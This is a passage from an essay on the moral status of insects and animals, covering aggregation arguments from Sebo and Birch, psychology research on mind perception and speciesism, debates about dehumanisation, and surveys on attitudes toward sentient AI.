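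That is a fair warning about trusting our sense of absurdity. But we also have little reason to trust our confidence in adding up welfare, since it comes mostly from small cases, such as rescuing five people instead of one. The same principle may not work for 10<sup>19</sup> insects.

Sebo thinks the conclusion requires less in practice than in theory. People know little about how to make insects' lives good. They may also help insects more in the long run by keeping humanity going, since humanity's future will affect how many sentient beings can exist later and how well they can live. And most insects die very young, so their lives may contain more pain than pleasure. In that case, the same total would be a reason to have fewer insects. People therefore can't decide what to do about insects from the 1,250 to one ratio alone, although it indicates how much is at stake for them.

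He applies similar reasoning to nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons. Even if the chance that they feel anything is extremely low, there may be enough of them for their total expected welfare to exceed everyone else's. He calls this "Pascal's bugging" and says that people could avoid it by ignoring extremely small probabilities. That wouldn't remove the problem about insects for anyone who thinks there is a substantial chance that insects feel pain.

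Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think the practical advice in Sebo's 2025 book *The Moral Circle* is too mild for his principles. Sebo recommends policies that help humans and other animals together, and says people should make some sacrifices while still meeting their own needs. They ask why human needs should be exempt from sacrifice if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh them. Sebo does allow that people might have a duty to devote most of their resources to nonhumans if they could one day do so sustainably.

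### Birch's precautions

Jonathan Birch tries to guide policy without calculating a total. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, calls a creature a sentience candidate if two things are true. The evidence must make sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the creature's welfare and design precautions. He counts adult insects as candidates. Insect larvae are only "investigation priorities", which means that further research could plausibly make them candidates. His framework has three principles:

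- People ought, at minimum, not to cause sentient beings gratuitous suffering, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if people take less than proportionate precautions.
- It is reckless or negligent to make a decision that creates a risk of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering what precautions would be proportionate.
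- Informed, democratic and inclusive processes, such as citizens' panels, should decide what is proportionate, and should reconsider when important new evidence appears.

A panel might consider a rule that pesticides for wasps' nests must kill quickly. Birch would have the panel debate whether the rule is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how the society handles similar risks. His own proposals are similar in scope. They include licensing insect farms and banning slaughter methods that needlessly prolong suffering, such as boiling animals that may be sentient alive without stunning them first.

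Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that nearly everything depends on what counts as "proportionate", which Birch leaves to human panels to decide. They imagine giving each species seats in proportion to its numbers, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience. If there were a 10% chance that insects have a millionth of human sentience, insects would get about a hundred representatives for every human one. Such a panel might find it proportionate to demolish London to prevent the animal deaths there every year. The two philosophers also ask what the cautious choice is when a runaway trolley will either kill a neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. If each ant has a millionth of human sentience, the colony counts for as much as ten neighbours.

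They are right that Birch doesn't explain why human interests should weigh as much as they would on an ordinary panel. But his first principle concerns suffering that people cause, so it doesn't cover the many insects in London killed by cold, hunger or spiders. It also doesn't require adding up insects and comparing the total with humanity's. A panel could follow it by asking, for each activity, whether people could achieve the same purpose with less suffering at a reasonable cost. It could answer that question for wasps' nests without knowing how many wasps equal a child.

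### Mattering without adding up

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's two premises determine how much concern each insect is due. To conclude that insects outweigh humanity, one must also assume that concern owed to different creatures adds up, and that a large enough sum of tiny interests can outweigh any large one. Someone who rejects either assumption can still accept that every insect has moral status, and even that each is due a millionth of the concern due to a human.

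Adding up welfare across individuals causes the same trouble when everyone is human. Many people deny that ten million mild headaches could be worse than one person's torture, and Parfit's repugnant conclusion is also about people. Nobody concludes from these cases that people with headaches lack moral status. So even if it is absurd to put insects first, that is at least as good a reason to doubt that welfare can be added up this way as to doubt that insects matter.

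An excerpt from Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, published by Lit Hub, describes a view that rejects adding up welfare across individuals. Suppose a rescue centre must choose between treating ten injured elephants and ten million injured ants. If an elephant has more to lose than an ant, on this view it has more to lose than any number of ants, so the centre should treat the elephants. The ants still have moral status, and the centre would have a reason to treat them if no elephants needed help. Sebo notes the awkward result that ten very happy people would make a better future than ten billion happy ones. He stays neutral on adding in the book, although he defended the rebugnant conclusion in 2023.

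Scanlon's contractualism limits adding across individuals in a different way, because people must justify a rule to each individual separately. In his example, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, since no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. If wasps had trustees, as Scanlon suggests animals might, each wasp could have a complaint, but the wasps couldn't combine their complaints to outweigh the child's.

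Other philosophers add harms together only when they are roughly similar in seriousness. On this view, enough cases of paralysis could outweigh one death, but no number of sore throats could. It is difficult to decide where to draw the line, because a series of slightly milder harms connects death to a sore throat. But the view lets numbers count where most people think they should, as in a choice between saving ten wasps and saving 5,000.

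Giving people extra weight but still adding everything up is less effective. If being a person doubled the strength of someone's claims, as in McMahan's illustration, the insects' advantage would fall only from 1,250 to 625. Rights do more, since they could forbid killing people to benefit insects. But the total would still determine how a government should spend money that nobody has a right to.

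In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) argues that we should give at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates. All the views that limit adding pains together are compatible with this. The woman could hold any of them and insist that no number of wasps outweighs her child's life, while accepting that each wasp's pain matters.

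## Whether people's concern follows the minds they see

The woman with the wasps' nest accepts that wasps feel pain but still doesn't care what happens to them. To find out how common this is, psychologists ask people what sort of mind they think a being has and how they would treat it, then check whether the answers are correlated.

### Thirteen characters

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, surveyed more than 2,000 people online about thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, a robot and God. Each person compared pairs of characters on a single question, such as which was better able to feel pain. The answers about eighteen mental capacities fell into two groups. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, while agency included self-control, planning, memory and telling right from wrong.

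The Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) reports that people rated normal adults highest on both agency and experience. They thought God had plenty of agency but little experience, and a dead woman had neither. They rated a fetus and a man in a persistent vegetative state low on agency and somewhere in the middle on experience.

Other people said which of the two characters they would find it more painful to harm if they had to harm one. Their reluctance to harm a character had a correlation of 0.85 with its experience and only 0.26 with its agency. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect step, and 0 that they were unrelated.) Judgments about which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death had a correlation of 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. So people seem to distinguish moral patients from moral agents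 much as philosophers do, and to use experience to pick out the patients.

One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette that "along with experience comes a suite of inalienable rights". That claim goes well beyond the survey, which asked how people would feel about harming a character, not what they owed it. The correlations come from only thirteen characters, and most of those with a lot of experience were human, so a person who cared only about humans would have given fairly similar answers to one who cared about experience.

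### Equal minds in different bodies

To tell these two people apart, researchers need cases in which a human and an animal have similar minds. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, each of which could spare one individual a day of pain for $10. The researchers then donated $100 of real money in the same proportions. On average, participants gave 68 points to humans and 32 to animals. They gave 69 to dogs and 31 to pigs. They gave 72 to humans with severe mental disabilities and 28 to chimpanzees.

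Afterwards the same people rated each group's mind from 0 to 100, as accurately as they could. They put intelligence at 67 for the chimpanzees and 54 for the disabled humans. They rated the capacity to feel pain and fear at 92 for the chimpanzees and 90 for the humans, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had given the humans more than two and a half times as much as the chimpanzees, though they didn't think the humans were any more able to suffer.

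A six-item questionnaire, with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", helped to predict these choices even after Caviola and colleagues allowed for people's beliefs about minds. In a separate group of 242 people, those who agreed more with such statements tended to score higher for racism (correlation 0.32) and sexism (0.41). The link with racism disappeared once the researchers allowed for a general liking for social hierarchies. They conclude that speciesism is a prejudice in the psychological sense. The findings give some support to Singer's comparison with racism as a description of people, but the correlations are modest, and many people who rank humans first are not racists. What to make of the findings is "a separate, moral question", according to a post on the research from the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

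In *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues went further and told people that the minds were equal. In the first experiment, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans who had the same mental capacities, either "lower" or "higher", and could all feel pain and suffer equally. Two individuals had a fatal disease, and there was medicine for only one. The second experiment, with 253 people, included some chimpanzees that had become as clever as a typical human, or cleverer.

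| Who needs the medicine | Human first | Either equally right | Chimpanzee first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-capacity human, lower-capacity chimpanzee | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Both with higher capacities | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Both with lower capacities | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Lower-capacity human, higher-capacity chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Second experiment: chimpanzee cleverer than the human | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

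Mental capacity mattered to people, since their preference for saving a human over a chimpanzee was weaker when the chimpanzee had greater capacities. But they usually chose the human even when the chimpanzee was cleverer. Capacity also counted for more in choices between two chimpanzees, where 48% would save the one with the higher capacities, than in choices between two humans, where 32% would.

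One possible explanation, suggested by Carl Cohen's argument about kinds, is that people protect an impaired human because humans typically reason, whatever that individual can do. To test this, Caviola and colleagues invented two species of extraterrestrial, one typically as clever as humans and the other typically about as clever as monkeys. If people thought as Cohen does, they should have favoured members of the cleverer species over members of the other. But 55% put humans ahead of the cleverer aliens and 60% put humans ahead of the less clever ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cohen's argument might still be correct, but it doesn't seem to be the reason most people put humans first.

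Another experiment fits Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to one's own side better. People were asked whether a rescuer who could feed only one group should choose trapped humans or trapped chimpanzees. 79% said that a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said that a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. Many people apparently think that each species may put its own members first, though the gap between the two figures suggests that some also think humans matter more, whoever is choosing.

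All these experiments measure whom people put first. Caviola and colleagues point out that parents may put their own children first without thinking that other children have a lower moral status, and the same could be true of someone who gives the medicine to the human. Whether people would harm an animal is a better test of whether they think it counts at all. When the only way to help a human was to harm a monkey, 57% of people were willing to harm it, and the rest were unwilling or would have flipped a coin. So species affects people's choices in a way that their beliefs about minds don't explain, but few of these people seem to think that a monkey's suffering counts for nothing.

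### Animals that might hurt someone

People may also care less about a wasp because it stings. In *Cruel Nature* (2014), Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin argued that earlier researchers had overlooked harmfulness. In four studies, they compared the moral standing people gave various animals with how harmful, intelligent and capable of suffering people thought the animals were. People gave less standing to animals they considered harmful, and differences in perceived intelligence or capacity to suffer didn't account for this. An animal's disposition to do harm mattered regardless of whether it was in a position to act on it. Harm to humans seemed to matter most.

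People seem to treat harmful animals as if they had forfeited some claim to concern. But a viper can't forfeit a claim by biting, and being venomous doesn't make its pain any milder. It's still sensible to keep away from a dangerous animal, and sometimes to kill it.

### Children and dogs

If people ranked beings only by the minds they saw in them, two groups who saw the same minds should rank them the same way. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks and Caviola, 2021) compared 207 American children aged five to nine with 222 adults. In the study's dilemmas, two boats were sinking and only one could be saved. With one human on one boat and one dog on the other, 35% of the children saved the human, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85% saved the human and 8% the dog. When there were 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while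 61% of the adults still saved the one human. Children cared less about pigs than about dogs, but only 57% of them chose one human over one pig, compared with 93% of adults.

Children and adults had very similar opinions about how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much each can feel. The results held after Wilks and Caviola left out the children who would save ten plates rather than a person, so the children weren't simply choosing the larger number. In a second, smaller study, the researchers asked what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do, in case the children had only been saying what they would like to do. The children's answers still differed from the adults'.

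That left open whether the children cared less about species or less about cleverness, since humans are cleverer than dogs. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated the two with a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all could feel pain and emotion equally. They tested 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, then 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. In both countries, children were less inclined than adults to save the human, whatever the monkey's intelligence, though the American difference could have been chance when the choice was between a clever monkey and a less clever person. American adults also favoured the cleverer of two people or two monkeys, while American children showed no clear preference.

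Children therefore seem to give less weight than adults to species as such. Wilks and Caviola suggest that adults' strong preference for humans is partly an ideology that people pick up in adolescence, as they learn how their society uses animals. This is a reasonable guess, but neither team followed the same children as they grew up, and the children in the 2021 study may still choose the dogs when they are adults.

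### Reasons not to see a mind

Research on eating meat gives the best reason to think that perceived minds matter more than the evidence so far might suggest. *Don't Mind Meat?*, by Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2012), reported three studies. In the first, people attributed lesser minds to animals they considered fit to eat. In the second, meat-eaters attributed less of a mind to a cow or sheep after reading that it would be slaughtered than after reading that it would go on grazing. In the third, people who expected to eat meat in a few minutes rated the animal's mind lower than people who expected to eat fruit did, and those who lowered their ratings more felt less bad.

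Someone who thought that a cow's mind had no bearing on how to treat it would have no motive to deny that it had one. If he plays down the cow's mind just before eating beef, he presumably feels that an animal with a fuller mind would have a stronger claim not to be eaten. His denial is therefore evidence that people connect mind with moral concern, and that they can find this connection uncomfortable.

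Perhaps part of the effect arises just because thinking of an animal as food makes its mind less noticeable. In an earlier study, Boyka Bratanova, Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian told people about a tree kangaroo that few of them would have heard of. People thought it less able to suffer if they had read that the locals eat it. Nobody in the study was about to eat tree kangaroo, so they had little guilt to escape. This explanation works less well for the people who were waiting for their meat. It also leaves intact the link between the mind people see in an animal and their concern for it, because those who thought the tree kangaroo less able to suffer also showed it less moral concern.

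Something similar may have happened in the first experiment of *Humans first*, where 41 people rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than the humans' even though they had just read that the two were equal. Caviola and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis, though including them didn't change the pattern. They remark that such downgrading may itself be motivated reasoning.

The woman at the back door, by contrast, admits that the wasps feel pain and is still indifferent to it. Most people in *Humans first* took a milder version of her position. They accepted that the chimpanzee felt as much as the human but still put the human first. The evidence on meat-eaters suggests that people are less comfortable with this position when they are also the ones doing the harm.

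### Slaves, rats and cockroaches

Nazi propaganda likened Jews to rats, and Hutu extremists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches. In *Less Than Human* (2011), the philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that people who commit atrocities often mean such language literally, and that believing their victims only look human helps them overcome their reluctance to kill. If he is right, mass killers resemble the meat-eaters, because they have to change how they see their victims before they can kill them.

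The philosopher Kate Manne disputes this in *Down Girl* (2017). She thinks people often treat others brutally while fully recognizing that they are human. They see their victims as rivals, traitors or upstarts, and only a human being can be any of those. Paul Bloom made a similar case in a *New Yorker* essay the same year. When Nazis in Vienna made Jews scrub the streets in front of jeering crowds, the point was to humiliate them, which assumes that they could feel humiliated. Slaveholders' laws punished enslaved people for crimes and often forbade anyone to teach them to read, which would have been pointless if the lawmakers had thought them mindless.

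Smith has replied that people can think of their victims as human and subhuman at once, and that this contradiction is part of what makes the victims seem monstrous. That would explain why the same regime humiliates people and compares them to vermin. It also makes his view hard to test against historical documents, because evidence that the killers saw their victims as human no longer counts against it.

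Experiments suggest that each side may be right about a different kind of violence. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham reported in 2017 that people who dehumanised potential victims were more willing to support harming them for gain, but not harming them because they deserved it. Someone who wants to punish an enemy needs him to understand and suffer, so denying his mind would defeat the purpose.

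Both sides mostly argue about whether killers deny their victims' *humanity*, which isn't the same as denying that they are conscious. People who call others rats know that rats feel pain. Claims about how much victims feel are more relevant. Some doctors in the slaveholding United States said that Black people felt less pain than white people, which resembles the way meat-eaters play down the minds of animals. But these doctors didn't say that Black people felt no pain, and many slaveholders relied on the whip, which works only on someone who feels it. They knew that Black people were conscious and still gave their suffering little weight. The case of a torturer who thinks his victim deserves it is less clear, because he may believe that the victim has moral status but has forfeited its protection.

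### Belief about machines

Artificial minds make it easier to study belief and concern separately, because people disagree so much about whether machines feel anything. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 2025) reported surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 responses in all. In 2023 about one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient. Asked about sentient AI, 38% supported giving it legal rights and 69% supported banning it.

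Most people didn't support legal rights for a machine even if it were sentient. But legal rights are a lot to ask, and someone could oppose them and still object to tormenting the machine. Wanting a ban doesn't show a lack of concern either. People might want one because they fear the machines or because they don't want anyone to create beings that could suffer.

### What an evolved morality would look like

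If moral feelings evolved because they helped our ancestors' groups, we should expect some of this pattern, in which people put their own kind first, accept that others are loyal to theirs, and give less weight to animals that threaten humans. Hostility to outsiders also spread in Choi and Bowles's simulation, though between human groups. Caviola and colleagues offer their own evolutionary explanation, which they call speculative. They think people's favouritism towards their own group may extend to all humans when the alternative is an animal. They add that people gain by seeming fair to anyone who might cooperate with them, and a monkey can't appreciate fairness. Even so, someone who is cruel to monkeys looks like a bad partner to other people.

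That last part is about how a good reputation benefits an individual, as in the theory that people choose fair partners. It doesn't require morality to improve the fitness of groups. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations from each other, or from the explanation that societies teach their members whom to favour. The results with children count against a fixed, inborn ranking already at full strength by age five. They don't rule out an evolved disposition that, like beards, appears later.

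Concern for animals' feelings fits Dearnaley's theory less well. If people's sense of who matters covered only the parties to a compact, as the theory holds, a cow's capacity to suffer should not move them, and they would have no need to play it down before eating meat. A defender can say that this pity spills over from pity for people. But a theory that explains concern for outsiders as spillover, and lack of concern as the system working properly, is compatible with almost any result.

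These findings could still matter to someone deciding what she owes. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, consider whether research into the sources of common intuitions about animals might debunk those intuitions. That would require tracing an intuition to something morally irrelevant, and people disagree about what is irrelevant. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, describes a continuing dispute over whether favouring one's own species is a prejudice. Singer never denied that most people favour their own species, so finding that they do can't settle the dispute.

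The woman might find the research on harmfulness more useful. If she finds that she would feel quite differently about a nest of stingless bees, although she has no reason to think they feel more pain than wasps, then some of her indifference to the wasps comes from their sting. The sting is a good reason to worry about her child, but she would have to explain why it makes a wasp's slow death matter less, either to the wasp or to her.
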